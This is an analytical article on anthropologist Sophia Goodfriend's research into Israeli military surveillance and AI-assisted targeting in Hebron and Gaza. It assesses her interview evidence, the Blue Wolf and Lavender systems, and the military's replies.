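# Sophia Goodfriend on AI-driven surveillance and targeting in the Israeli military

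## Sophia Goodfriend's career, methods and sources

Sophia Goodfriend is an anthropologist and journalist who studies how the Israeli military uses automated surveillance and artificial intelligence, and how this affects Palestinians and the soldiers who operate the systems. She works mainly on the West Bank, which Israel has held under military rule since 1967, and the Gaza Strip, which Israel bombed heavily after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Much of her writing concerns Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts communications and builds data and AI tools. Goodfriend describes it as the equivalent of the US National Security Agency.

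Goodfriend has a BA in American studies from Tufts University and an MA in social sciences from the University of Chicago, according to her Duke University profile from when she was a doctoral student. Duke awarded her a PhD in cultural anthropology in 2024. She then became a postdoctoral fellow in the Middle East Initiative at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center. In June 2025 the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, which funds research on violence, announced that she would move to Pembroke College, Cambridge, that October on a three-year fellowship. Boston Review's *Artificial Reason*, the transcript of a May 2026 panel, lists her current posts as the Pembroke fellowship and a non-resident fellowship at Harvard.

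Goodfriend has not yet published a book. The Belfer Center lists two unfinished manuscripts based on her fieldwork, without a title or publication date for either. Her stated purpose in going to Cambridge was to finish the academic one.

### The dissertation and the fieldwork

Goodfriend's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Dispossession* (2024), is based on three years of ethnographic observation and interviews. She worked with Israeli intelligence veterans, Palestinian advocates and influencers, and civilians living under surveillance. An earlier Duke University description of the project also lists technology workers, entrepreneurs and policy-makers. Her journal article *Algorithmic State Violence* (2023) reports twenty-four months of fieldwork, divided between Tel Aviv, Jerusalem, Hebron and Ramallah. The dissertation's higher figure presumably includes later research.

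The dissertation covers the period from the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, to the AI-supported warfare of the 2020s. Goodfriend argues that the commercial appetite for data and software became entangled with the violent dispossession of Palestinians, and that this entrenched the war. She describes two mechanisms: algorithmic systems extended the army's reach into the most intimate parts of Palestinians' lives, and the economic value Israelis placed on developing algorithms drew soldiers and military strategy away from the aim of reducing bloodshed.

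Long interviews are a good way to study both. But Goodfriend also writes that the new technologies drove up arrests, displacement and deaths. Establishing that causal claim would require counting arrests and deaths and separating the effect of the software from the effects of changed orders, new governments and the war itself. Duke's repository embargoed the full text until 8 September 2026, so for twenty months outside readers had to judge the finding largely by her articles.

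Goodfriend is open about how much a researcher's identity affects access in this field. As a Hebrew-speaking Jewish American, she could reach Israeli veterans, military archives and technology firms "in a way that most Palestinian researchers never could". In February 2022 she interviewed Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned the route of Israel's separation wall in the West Bank and now markets facial recognition to police forces. She had written to him in Hebrew, presenting herself as a researcher who wanted to understand how the military framed the benefits of biometric surveillance.

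Goodfriend reports that high-ranking men like Tirza would talk only as long as her questions avoided what her dissertation adviser, the anthropologist Rebecca Stein, calls "the public secret of the missing occupation". They would discuss innovation and humane intentions but not the brutality of military rule. When she pressed Tirza for specific examples of what biometric surveillance had achieved, he answered with generalities about automatic systems that reduce terrorism. The interview is therefore good evidence of how a former planner presents and sells the technology, but almost worthless as evidence of whether it works.

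The way Goodfriend met Palestinian residents also skewed her sources. Issa Amro, a co-founder of the Hebron group Youth Against Settlements, showed her around the city and introduced her to a woman she calls Samira, who had military cameras on her roof. Amro had already worked with reporters to publicise the army's surveillance. A campaigner's introduction gives access to people who would otherwise be hard to reach, but it probably also leads to people who have a grievance and are ready to voice it. Their accounts may be entirely accurate, but they are not a representative sample of the city. Goodfriend uses Tirza's and Amro's real names, with their consent, and pseudonyms for the other people she interviewed.

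The article relies on other people's interviews for one important group, the soldiers who describe photographing Palestinians for Blue Wolf, an application troops use to look people up in a military database. These soldiers gave their testimonies to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects veterans' accounts. The article's numbers, such as how many faces a soldier had to record per shift, come from those testimonies and from the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*.

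### What the interviews can and cannot establish

A lawyer examines a targeting system by comparing conduct with rules. One such analysis concludes that Lavender, a system reported to score people in Gaza by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group, violates international humanitarian law. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss the analysis in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). An engineer would want the data and the code, and would test the system's output against cases with known answers. Goodfriend has neither the code nor the training to do this, and at the Boston Review panel she deferred to the speakers with technical backgrounds.

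Goodfriend differs less from investigative reporters, since she and they both interview anonymous veterans. Yuval Abraham, the Israeli journalist who revealed Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, mainly asks his sources for operational facts, such as what a system is called, who approved what, and how many bystanders the rules allowed. Goodfriend asks more about routine and how the work came to feel normal. Their evidence also overlaps. *"NAZA" and Israel's History of Automated Warfare* (2026), her essay on a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, quotes officers who were talking to Abraham and offers her own interpretation of what they reveal about liberal Israelis.

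Her own interviewing is easiest to see in *The Israeli military and tech industry collaborate on user-friendly software tools* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Document*. In late May 2024 she met a reservist she calls Isaac in a West Jerusalem café. He had spent the first months of the war on an intelligence base, where the army encouraged analysts to use targeting lists generated by algorithms. Speaking on condition of anonymity, he told her that using the systems felt like typing a name into any other search engine and scrolling through the results. Another veteran, Ben, had served in 2014 in a unit devoted to big data and machine learning, and remembered civilian contractors in jeans working next to conscripts in uniform.

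This is first-hand testimony about practice that a manual or press release would not supply, but it is limited to what users could observe. Someone who searches for a name does not see how the program ranked the results, and Ben's memories were ten years old when he shared them. In the same passage, Goodfriend describes what Lavender displayed to its users without attributing the description to anyone. Abraham had published his account of Lavender in April 2024, before she met Isaac, so a reader cannot tell how much of it Isaac confirmed.

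Residents' accounts need similar handling. A Hebron woman whom Goodfriend calls Amahl told her that she has felt watched even in her bedroom since the army put up a camera facing her house. Neighbours were passing on rumours that the army could see through walls. These accounts are strong evidence of fear and of how it changes what people do at home, but they do not show what the cameras can record, and Goodfriend does not use them to make that case.

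Reservists can speak with authority about why they went along with something, but what they say about ministers' motives is informed opinion. For example, an intelligence reservist told Goodfriend in July 2025 that "the political leaders were interested in massive destruction". She quotes the remark in a 2026 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, which the website Your Democracy reposted under its own headlines.

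Goodfriend's conversations with veterans cannot establish the systems' error rates. To measure those, the military's own checkers would have to take a set of people a system had flagged, find out who they really were, and count the mistakes. The figure of about 10 per cent that Goodfriend repeats for Lavender came from officers who spoke to Abraham. At the Boston Review panel, she said that the army's automatic translation tools are known to have very high error rates, but gave no number. A few dozen conversations, however candid, also cannot show how often a practice occurs. Readers cannot check an anonymous veteran's rank or unit, or know what sort of veteran agrees to talk to a critic of the army.

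### Her writings by date

Goodfriend writes for scholars and general readers, often about the same material. The table lists her main pieces. The London Review of Books has published one essay and three blog posts, and the Society for Cultural Anthropology published a short piece in a series on the Gaza war. The Arab Reform Initiative says she has also written for *Foreign Policy*, *The Baffler* and *Boston Review*.

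| Date | Outlet | Piece |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Visual Anthropology Review* | "A Street View of Occupation", article on Google Maps in Hebron |
| 6 April 2022 | *+972 Magazine* | "The Start-Up Spy State" |
| 12 July 2023 | *London Review of Books* blog | Post on the Israeli assault on Jenin |
| 10 August 2023 | *International Journal of Middle East Studies* | "Algorithmic State Violence", peer-reviewed article |
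| 10 November 2023 | *London Review of Books* blog | Post on Tel Aviv and Gaza in the first weeks of the war |
| Summer 2024 (written) | Society for Cultural Anthropology | "Algorithmic Supply Chains" |
| 10 October 2024 | *London Review of Books* | "Kill Lists" |
| Autumn 2024 | *Document* | Essay on user-friendly military software |
| 28 January 2025 | *London Review of Books* blog | Post on leaked documents about technology companies |
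| 27 July 2026 | *The New York Review of Books* | Essay on the origins of the targeting systems |
| 23 October 2026 | *The Nation* | Essay on the film *NAZA* |

The journal article is the most useful source on her method, because its notes record who said what to whom. The magazine essays are broader in scope but less precise about where details come from. Her vocabulary is also more pointed than a news agency's. For instance, she interprets Hebron through the framework of "settler colonialism", which many Israelis would reject.

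### Scores, thresholds and AI-assisted targeting

Several of the systems she writes about score people using an old and fairly simple technique. Developers start with people whose status they already know, in this case Palestinians who had carried out attacks. They record features of those people and use an algorithm to find which are more common among them than in the rest of the population. Each feature gets a weight, and in the simplest version the program scores a new person by adding up the weights that apply. The score measures how closely the person resembles the known cases, not what the person has done or plans to do.

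Goodfriend describes an early algorithm that the Israeli military built in the 2010s to find "lone wolf" attackers before they acted. The developers used the telecommunications records and social media accounts of known assailants, and treated features such as marital status as predictors. The algorithm then rated other Palestinians from one to ten.

Someone has to choose the threshold score above which the army acts. An intelligence officer who trained conscripts in the late 2010s told Goodfriend that the idea was to pick "the top 10,000 out of the entire population". The military put people with high scores, including civilians with no security record, under closer surveillance or arrested them.

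Suppose 200 of two million adults will at some point attack someone, and a model ranks all 200 in its top 10,000. A list of those 10,000 people would include 9,800, or 98 per cent, who would never have attacked anyone. Cutting the list to 1,000 names would still leave at least 800 harmless people on it, and any real model would then leave out some of the 200 attackers. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A cut-off by rank also produces 10,000 names in a quiet year as well as in a violent one.

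The harm from wrongly listing someone depends on what follows, which may be a tapped phone, a night in detention or an air strike. Mistakes are also hard to measure, because nobody ever establishes whether most people on such a list belong there. "Colonel Yoav", who led data science and AI at Unit 8200, said in a talk around 2023 that the task was to start from the known members of a group and find the rest. The people outside the known set therefore include hidden members as well as bystanders, so the developers have no set of people known to be innocent to test against.

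The use of such software in air strikes is usually called AI-assisted targeting. The software proposes a person or place, and a human approves the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes digital tools that reportedly "help determine" whom or what the Israeli military attacks and when. The tools Goodfriend lists include scoring, object recognition in satellite images, and facial recognition for compiling lists of suspected militants. She prefers the term "automation" because "AI" covers many unrelated programs. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision once a person has activated it.

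Lavender and the Gospel, a companion system reported to propose buildings and other places to strike, both assist human decisions. In the abstract of her 2026 conference paper *Israel, AI, and the Military*, Goodfriend calls such systems "AI-assisted" and "decision support", and her criticism concerns the people who approve what they propose. She argues that analysts who see the battlefield through keyword searches and machine-translated transcripts lose some of their capacity for moral judgement. Veterans are the right people to ask about this, but knowing how much of the loss comes from the software would require interviews with analysts who worked by older methods.

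## Automated surveillance of Palestinians in Hebron and the West Bank

### The "lone wolf" algorithm

Israel developed its early scoring algorithm in response to a wave of stabbings, shootings and car-rammings that began in October 2015. Many of the attackers were "lone wolves", who acted without an organisation. According to the Moshe Dayan Center's *The Wave of Lone Wolf Attacks in Israel*, the suicide bombers of the Second Intifada had depended on organisations, relatives and friends, whereas many of the new attackers looked for support in online communities. Israeli intelligence turned to social media because its existing methods, built around watching known groups, gave little warning of attackers such as a teenager with a knife.

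The officer who told Goodfriend about the top 10,000 also said that, under the logic of such a ranking, "every Palestinian is a suspect". She quotes him in the New York Review essay that Your Democracy reposted. The remark fits the method, since ranking a population requires first collecting data on everyone in it.

Nery Ramati's doctoral thesis, *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (2025), gives a much fuller account of what is probably the same tool. Ramati, who had defended Palestinians in the Israeli military courts, interviewed retired agents of the Israeli Security Agency, or Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service. The agency built the tool with military intelligence and switched it on in mid-January 2016. The period, the purpose and the military's role all match Goodfriend's description, but she calls the data narrow, while Ramati's sources describe a wide range of data,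 including phone locations and data from facial recognition cameras.

A retired agent whom Ramati calls DB said the agency first narrowed the population to men aged 16 to 25 who used social media, belonged to no organisation and lived in areas of intense conflict, which left about 200,000 people. DB said the developers then gave the program what the services knew about the lone attackers of 2015, including their social media feeds and their movements before the attack. They also added some profiles of attackers who had not acted alone, to serve as negative examples. If the developers used no other negative examples, the program learned to distinguish lone attackers from organised ones rather than attackers from harmless young men.

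Field agents reviewed the alerts. At first there were dozens a day, and DB recalled that most were irrelevant. The alerts improved after the agents fed their assessments back into the program, but it still produced about twenty names a day in both tense and calm periods. If those names were all new, they would come to 7,300 a year, so even if the program caught every real attacker, most of the people it flagged would have been harmless, as with the list of 10,000.

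The developers knew about this difficulty. Sason Elia, who headed the agency's information technology division, told a newspaper that half a million people had written posts about wanting to kill Jews, and that the problem was knowing who meant it. The Forward's *Israeli Social Media Monitoring Cuts Terror Attacks* cites a study in which about 60 per cent of the lone attackers of 2015 to 2017 had posted messages on social media. But there were only a few hundred attackers, compared with half a million people who had written angry posts, so a post alone was a weak sign that its writer would attack.

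If a person the tool had named seemed about to act, for instance because he had just posted a picture with a weapon, agents had him detained immediately. More often they telephoned the person to say they were watching, or asked the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, to talk to him. Journalismfund.eu's *How Israel jails Palestinians*, an investigation datelined Hebron, describes hundreds of arrests over eighteen months, including some of people who may not have fully decided to attack anyone. Prosecutors could not charge these people with crimes they had not committed, so they charged some with incitement on social media. Ramati came to the subject through a shy 19-year-old called Sohaib. Police had questioned him only once, asking whether he was planning an attack, which he denied, and whether a Facebook page was his.

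Israeli officials call the tool a success. Nadav Argaman, then head of the agency, said it had helped to stop 1,100 attacks, and a former head of its cyber unit estimated hundreds. In June 2018 Gilad Erdan, then public security minister, said that a related monitoring system had caught more than 200 people who confessed to planning attacks, according to Inquirer's *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring*. A confession is better evidence than an alert, but these suspects confessed after the system had caught them. A conviction adds little independent confirmation, because the military courts, which try West Bank Palestinians, have a conviction rate that Ramati puts at 99.7 per cent. DB explained that the officials' totals differ so much because counting every warning call gives thousands, while counting only arrests gives far fewer. Both methods count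 what the agency did and don't show how many of these people would have attacked.

Ramati therefore looked at the violence itself. The agency recorded 601 attacks in October 2015 and 237 in December, so most of the fall came before the tool started work. By the spring of 2016 the monthly count was back to around 100, close to where it had been a year earlier. A t-test comparing the averages before and after gave a p-value of 0.16, meaning that if the tool had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16 per cent of the time. A p-value does not give the probability that the tool works, though Ramati suggests that a security agency might read this one as an 84 per cent chance that it does. The army was also punishing attackers' families and arresting online agitators in the same months, and comparing two averages cannot separate the effects of those measures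 from the effect of the software.

Ramati thinks the agency could have warned or arrested 2,000 randomly chosen young men who were politically active on Facebook and had the same effect, if there was any. This is the right comparison, though it remains a thought experiment.

### Wolf Pack, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf

The army's next systems gave soldiers on patrol access to a database, whereas the lone wolf algorithm had sorted records remotely. Goodfriend studied these systems in Hebron, a city in the southern West Bank. Hundreds of soldiers guard the roughly 800 Israeli settlers who live in and around its Old City, among some 30,000 Palestinians.

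Israel had long used biometric identification, which recognises people by physical features such as the face, on Palestinians. It introduced biometric identity cards in 1999 for labourers crossing from Gaza, and by 2004 all Palestinian workers in Gaza and the West Bank held them. In 2019 it fitted the major crossings with biometric cameras. Blue Wolf, which the army launched in October 2020, let soldiers run the same kind of check on any street.

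Before Blue Wolf, a soldier who stopped a man in Hebron called an operations room, which passed the man's details to the brigade to check with the District Coordination Office. The man waited under guard for the twenty to thirty minutes this took. With Blue Wolf, the soldier scans an identity card or photographs a face. The phone or tablet then shows the person's entry in Wolf Pack, the army's database of West Bank Palestinians, with an address, employment record, permits and a colour. Red means detain the person, yellow means delay him and green means let him go. Goodfriend does not explain how the army assigns the colours.

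A check that takes seconds is better for a man on his way to work than one that takes half an hour. But faster checks also let soldiers do more of them. At a minute each, a patrol could check 25 people in the 25 minutes it once needed for one. Whether residents lose less time overall depends on how many more of them soldiers stop, and commanders set targets that pushed that number up.

Veterans told Breaking the Silence that officers set quotas for photographs to fill the database. One described an order to collect ten faces. Another, who served in Hebron in 2020, said officers would ask for at least twenty matches before a guard shift and that soldiers competed over the numbers. He said soldiers didn't need to suspect anyone, because "the point was to take photos". *The Washington Post* reported that the units with the most "pairings", photographs matched to a person's details, could win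 a film night off base.

Some soldiers recalled a quota of 1,500 pairings a week, and *Haaretz* reported in March 2022 that soldiers had to enter fifty Palestinians per shift. Goodfriend presents the second number as a consequence of the first, but a single soldier would need thirty shifts a week to reach 1,500, so the weekly figure must describe a whole unit. In the testimonies, soldiers consistently describe commanders demanding quotas, which seem to have varied from ten faces to fifty.

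The veterans agree less about consent. One described greeting people politely and asking for permission. Another said that if a man refused while surrounded by four armed soldiers, an assertive squad commander would photograph him anyway. In November 2021, the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem published a video of soldiers entering a residential building in Hebron and lining up school-age children. Goodfriend writes that most people in the database never agreed to be in it.

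*Automated Apartheid*, a May 2023 Amnesty International report that Goodfriend summarises in a note, describes the Red Wolf system. Cameras at major checkpoints in Hebron scan the faces of people passing through, and the system automatically adds their data to Wolf Pack, so soldiers no longer need to choose whom to photograph. A resident who must cross a checkpoint to buy bread therefore has no practical way to stay out of the database.

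Amnesty's account describes the checkpoints before the Gaza war, so it is a poor guide to how the software works now. The hardware was still there a year later. Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024) includes a photograph from that year showing at least eight cameras at the checkpoint on Hebron's Shuhada Street. Camera coverage is also dense in parts of Jerusalem, where Amnesty found one or two cameras every five metres in the Old City and the Palestinian neighbourhood of Sheikh Jarrah, as Global Voices notes.

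### The promise of less friction

Israeli generals presented this surveillance as a step towards a "frictionless" occupation, in which technology would reduce contact between soldiers and Palestinians. When Blue Wolf was new, the commander Amit Cohen called Hebron a "smart city" whose sensors could distinguish the unusual from the normal. Goodfriend connects this language to "shrinking the conflict", a political idea of the time associated with the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman, who proposed easing Palestinians' movement and economic life under military rule instead of pursuing a final peace agreement. She also cites an older precedent, Israeli leaders' promise of an "enlightened occupation" after taking the territories in 1967.

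Dany Tirza, the retired general who planned the separation wall, gave Goodfriend the fullest version of the military's case. During the Second Intifada, he said, the army treated almost every young man between 17 and 25 as a possible terrorist, especially if he was single and came from a refugee camp. Soldiers strip-searched such men at checkpoints and detained them without warrants. This humiliated many people and still missed attackers who did not fit the profile. Tirza told her that biometrics were a way "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone".

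If soldiers must stop people, it's better that they stop a named suspect than everyone of a certain age, and Goodfriend does not dispute that the old methods were brutal. But Tirza had left the army before Blue Wolf appeared, so he was describing what planners had hoped for, not what happened in Hebron after 2020.

His argument also leaves out that Wolf Pack needs an entry for everyone a soldier might stop, because the soldier expects a colour for each person. A camera can pick one wanted man out of a crowd without a record of anyone else. For the system to tell soldiers to leave a harmless person alone, the army first has to photograph him, and in Hebron it sent armed men to stop people on the street and do so.

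Some soldiers understood their task differently from Tirza. A former soldier named Ori told openDemocracy, whose reporter visited in February 2023, that the army controls Palestinians by making them "feel like we are everywhere". Goodfriend likewise describes an older doctrine under which troops were to make their presence known. Cameras serve that aim well, but the aim is hard to reconcile with a promise that people will barely notice the occupation.

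### Life under the cameras

The residents' accounts are most relevant to the promise where they describe contact with soldiers. Samira, the mother of six whom Issa Amro introduced to Goodfriend, has had military cameras on her roof since early 2021. The cameras need rebooting after power cuts and repairs after bad weather, and the only way to reach them is through her front door, across the living room and up the stairs. Soldiers come without warning. Once, when nobody was home, they broke the door off its hinge.

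When Goodfriend asked whether the army had come in before, Samira said it had, "but only every so often". Her son complained, and the military's civil administration told him the visits were necessary. Samira now keeps her hijab on when she sits at home alone and hesitates to go out in case the soldiers arrive. This is the strongest evidence in the article against the idea that the technology reduces friction, because Samira describes what happened in her own house and compares it with what came before. The cause is also plain, since soldiers came in more often because of a device that the army had advertised as a substitute for them.

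Amahl, who lives a few hundred metres away, has no camera on her roof, but soldiers cut down the oak that screened her patio and put up a pole with a camera facing the front door. Her son hung a tarpaulin to block the view, and soldiers took it down the next day. She no longer goes out to the patio without a scarf. In earlier years, soldiers had mapped the inside of her house at night, and had once shut the family out for hours while they used it to watch the neighbours. Amahl described the camera as an addition to this earlier surveillance, and said she now also worried that soldiers would stop her children on the way home from school, photograph them and arrest them.

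Amro argued that the systems' mistakes endanger people. He told Goodfriend that Blue Wolf had identified a 13-year-old girl as a security threat on her way home from school, and that soldiers had held her for five hours. He feared that a nervous or fanatical soldier might shoot someone the system marked red.

Goodfriend heard this story from Amro, not from the girl or her family, and it doesn't explain what went wrong. The program may have matched her face to someone else's entry. It may have recognised her correctly but shown a wrong rating, or the soldiers may have ignored the rating on the screen. Better cameras would fix a mismatched face but not a wrong rating. The older method of checking by radio could also have led to a wrongful detention, so a single case cannot show that the error rate rose. It does show a drawback of the colour scheme, which gives a soldier an instruction but no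 reason for it that he could weigh against seeing that the person is a schoolgirl.

### Profit and politics

Goodfriend uses this material to revise two theories about why such systems spread. The sociologist Shoshana Zuboff coined "surveillance capitalism" for an economy in which technology firms grow by profiting from their users' private information. The anthropologist Darren Byler, who studied the treatment of Uyghurs in northwest China, adapted the idea to people the state does not protect. In what he calls "terror capitalism", private firms and police forces jointly extract data from a minority in the name of security. Byler holds that economic incentives mainly drive the process.

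Goodfriend accepts much of this for Hebron. Soldiers did unpaid data entry for systems that private contractors helped develop, residents had no choice about supplying the data, and former officers could later market their experience abroad. But she reverses Byler's order of importance. In her view, the primary aim is political: Israeli settler colonialism, the displacement of Palestinians to sustain a Jewish majority. Profit follows from that aim and helps keep it going.

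Goodfriend's main economic argument is that military rule costs Israeli society so much that any overall gain is doubtful. A state seeking only profit would presumably have ended it. This is a reasonable objection to a simple profit theory, but it doesn't rule out profit as a motive, because a policy can lose money for a country and still enrich the companies and retired generals who lobby for it. Goodfriend also writes that the system sustains an elite class of entrepreneurs.

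The army says it wants to prevent attacks, which is a third possible explanation. That motive is also political, but it differs from a wish to push Palestinians out. A quota of fifty faces per shift fits all three explanations equally well. Interviews with residents cannot reveal the motives of the people who ordered the system. Choosing between the explanations would take evidence such as procurement files, minutes of the meetings at which officers approved the cameras, or a comparison of where the army put the cameras with where settlers wanted to expand.

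Goodfriend counts losing the free use of one's home as "dispossession" because it takes away the possibility of a dignified life there. Samira and Amahl had both lost that free use, though Goodfriend reports that neither said Blue Wolf would drive her out of Hebron. The interviews support the claim of dispossession in Goodfriend's sense, but they do not show that the technology has caused families to leave.

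Hebron is also an unusual place to test a general theory. Goodfriend calls the city representative of the occupation but also extreme, and notes that only Jerusalem also has settlements and Palestinian homes within the same urban space. In a village that soldiers rarely visit, Blue Wolf might shorten the occasional check and change little else. The article gives no count of stops, home entries or detentions before October 2020 to compare with later years. The closest it comes to a baseline is Samira's "only every so often", which covers a single house.

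In the spring of 2022, Palestinians carried out a series of attacks inside Israel, and the army responded with raids across the West Bank. Goodfriend reports that Israeli forces killed 167 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem that year, and Palestinian assailants killed 29 Israelis, the highest toll in almost two decades. She writes that this came only a few months after the army implemented Blue Wolf, but by her own dating the army launched it about eighteen months before the spring attacks.

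The deaths are evidence against the boast that smart systems would calm the West Bank, but much weaker evidence that the systems made it more violent. The raids took place in many towns besides Hebron, and commanders ordered them in response to killings in Israeli cities. Blue Wolf was designed to identify people whom soldiers had already stopped, so it could have worked as intended and still not prevented an attack by a man no patrol had met.

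## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and the dispute over precision and human control, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, before the war began, Goodfriend argued in +972 Magazine that algorithms made warfare easier to sustain and that automated weapons had turned Israeli assaults on Gaza into an annual event. "Annual" was roughly accurate, since Israel had bombed Gaza in May 2021, August 2022 and May 2023, but three campaigns are too few to show that the software made them more frequent. After October 2023, the argument shifted from how often Israel bombed Gaza to how many targets it struck and how many people it killed.

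### From surveillance data to air strike

Most of what outsiders know about the targeting systems comes from two investigations that Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, in November 2023 and April 2024. Goodfriend relies heavily on both. In her October 2024 London Review of Books essay, *Kill Lists*, she adds that her own sources confirmed the wide use of the tools Lavender, Where's Daddy? and the Gospel.

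The targeting process reportedly starts with data about Gaza's residents, including phone calls, messages, locations, social media and drone images. Lavender scores the residents, and officers set the threshold for treating someone as a target. Human Rights Watch believes Lavender uses "positive unlabelled learning", the approach Colonel Yoav described in his talk. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, mentions possible warning signs such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

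The Gospel's suggested targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army reportedly attacks so that shocked residents will put pressure on Hamas. Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of marked people and alerts operators when one of them reaches a particular place, often the family home. An analyst approves the target, planners choose a weapon and estimate how many bystanders it will kill, and a commander decides whether to strike.

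Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with the tracking function, but could not document when or where the army used any of the systems, or how much other intelligence it combined with them. The organisation also warned that people in a war zone often change phones. Such changes can affect the scoring as well as the tracking. On 13 October 2023 the military ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and from then on a new address was no longer a reason for suspicion. Unless the developers adjusted for this, a system that counted moves as suspicious would have raised the scores of ordinary families.

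### The reported numbers

*Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) summarises reporting that Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Ynet recounts that, according to Abraham's sources, the intelligence unit checked a random sample and found the system right 90 per cent of the time. One officer told Abraham he spent twenty seconds on each target. If these figures held for the whole list, about 3,700 entries would be wrong, and the human review would have taken one person about 206 hours, or 26 working days.

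These figures illustrate the scale of the problem and are not an estimate of deaths. The army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, and the twenty-second figure applies to some officers at one stage of the war. The error rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

The officers' review would have caught few of the system's mistakes. According to the accounts in Fortune (2024), officers mostly just confirmed that the person was a man, which would rule out women the system had marked by mistake but not wrongly marked men.

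The length of the list does not by itself explain the haste, because the army could have spent longer checking each name if its commanders had accepted a slower campaign. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in a little over three weeks. Unit 8200 alone has several thousand personnel.

### Precision and the twenty-second approval

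Later in April 2024, Goodfriend wrote in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* that Israel was not using fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. She was responding to commentators who had reacted to the Lavender report by imagining weapons that had escaped human control. The legal and technical experts she interviewed attributed the killing to human decisions. Commanders had reportedly relaxed the criteria for killing someone at home and raised the number of civilians who could die in a strike. They also used cheap unguided bombs on what one officer called "garbage targets".

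Goodfriend bases her criticism of precision on these decisions. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff until early 2023, had told reporters that "AI makes our fighting more moral" because the army had exact intelligence for every bomb. But identifying a target correctly does not limit how many other people the bomb kills. Suppose the army strikes 100 listed people in their homes, ten of them wrongly identified, and each strike kills the target and four bystanders. The strikes would kill 410 innocent people. Perfect identification would prevent ten strikes and reduce that number to 360. Keeping the faulty list but limiting bystander deaths to one per strike would reduce it to 110. The reservist whom Goodfriend quotes in the essay that Your Democracy reposted said similarly that even if everyone worked professionally, producing targets on a massive scale "will still cause enormous amounts of damage".

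Her other criticism is that human approval means little when it takes seconds. *Algorithmic targeting* (2025), from the Brussels research group GRIP, discusses the same problem using a distinction between "meaningful human control" and "nominal human input", which the State of Palestine had drawn in a communication to the United Nations. Reviewers can correct a system only if they have time, some information besides the system's output, and the freedom to reject that output. Human Rights Watch cites studies of "automation bias", the tendency to keep trusting a program's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

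Goodfriend's own interviews are most useful on whether soldiers were free to reject targets. A reservist she calls David told her that before the war his unit had only monitored people, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations. Once the war began, the unit began treating them as possible targets because the commander "felt he needed to show some kind of success". Mobile networks were down and Hamas members had thrown away their phones, so the intelligence got worse as the demand for targets rose. David said the unit responded by lowering its standards.

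David's account is first-hand evidence of pressure from above, but it is limited evidence about the role of software. He does not say that an algorithm chose the names his unit passed to the air force, and a commander could have lowered the standard for a handwritten list too. It is also unclear whether David and Isaac, the reservist in Goodfriend's *Document* essay, are different men. She had met Isaac a few weeks earlier, also in a West Jerusalem café.

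In the same essay, Goodfriend writes that the systems let the military bypass the analysts, munitions experts and lawyers whose approval it once required. Two years later, in *The Nation*, Goodfriend cites reports that military lawyers signed off on the strikes. Both accounts can be true only if the legal review had become perfunctory. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, thought this likely, suggesting in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that with so many strikes, legal advice might have amounted to checking whether the predicted deaths were under a set limit.

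### The military's reply

The Israeli military agrees with Goodfriend that people make the decisions, and offers this as its main defence. In April 2024 it told the *Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

According to the military's fullest account (IDF 2024, last updated in October 2026), the Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might investigate. The analyst examines the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then weighs legal and humanitarian considerations before deciding whether to strike. Each strike requires its own estimate of civilian harm, and neither tool can be the sole basis for a target.

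This account of the rules does not address what Abraham's and Goodfriend's sources say people did. Officers can be under orders to verify every target and still spend only twenty seconds on each. The IDF (2025) came closest to addressing this in a reply to *The New York Times*, which had reported that some units treated a listing on Lavender as sufficient confirmation. The military said it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It also pointed out that the claim came from three officers out of more than a hundred interviewees, which is a fair reason not to assume the practice was universal.

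In its reply to the *Guardian*, the military said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is harder to accept than the others because, about a year earlier, Colonel Yoav had described such a tool in his talk and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. Both statements could be accurate only if the army had since stopped using it.

The military also defends fast targeting as a necessity. Thousands of militants had invaded Israel, rockets were falling on its cities, and Hamas had tens of thousands of fighters and hundreds of kilometres of tunnels among civilians. The military says analysts could not sort so much intelligence by hand, and that international law sets no limit on the number or pace of lawful strikes. This argument for speed is strong for the period when gunmen were still inside Israel, but weaker for a strike on a junior member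 of Hamas asleep at home, whom the army could have watched for another day. The law of war allows attacks on members of an armed group even when they are not fighting, but it forbids a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, which is small when the target is one junior fighter.

Software could also reduce civilian deaths. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, the cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott tells Gabriel Colodro that a program can model a building's surroundings and show that a bomb from one direction would hit a neighbouring house while one from another would face open ground. Colodro also notes that Abraham's own sources said strikes depended on an estimate of collateral damage. So the army did count expected civilian deaths, but how reliable the estimates were and how many deaths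 it accepted remain in dispute.

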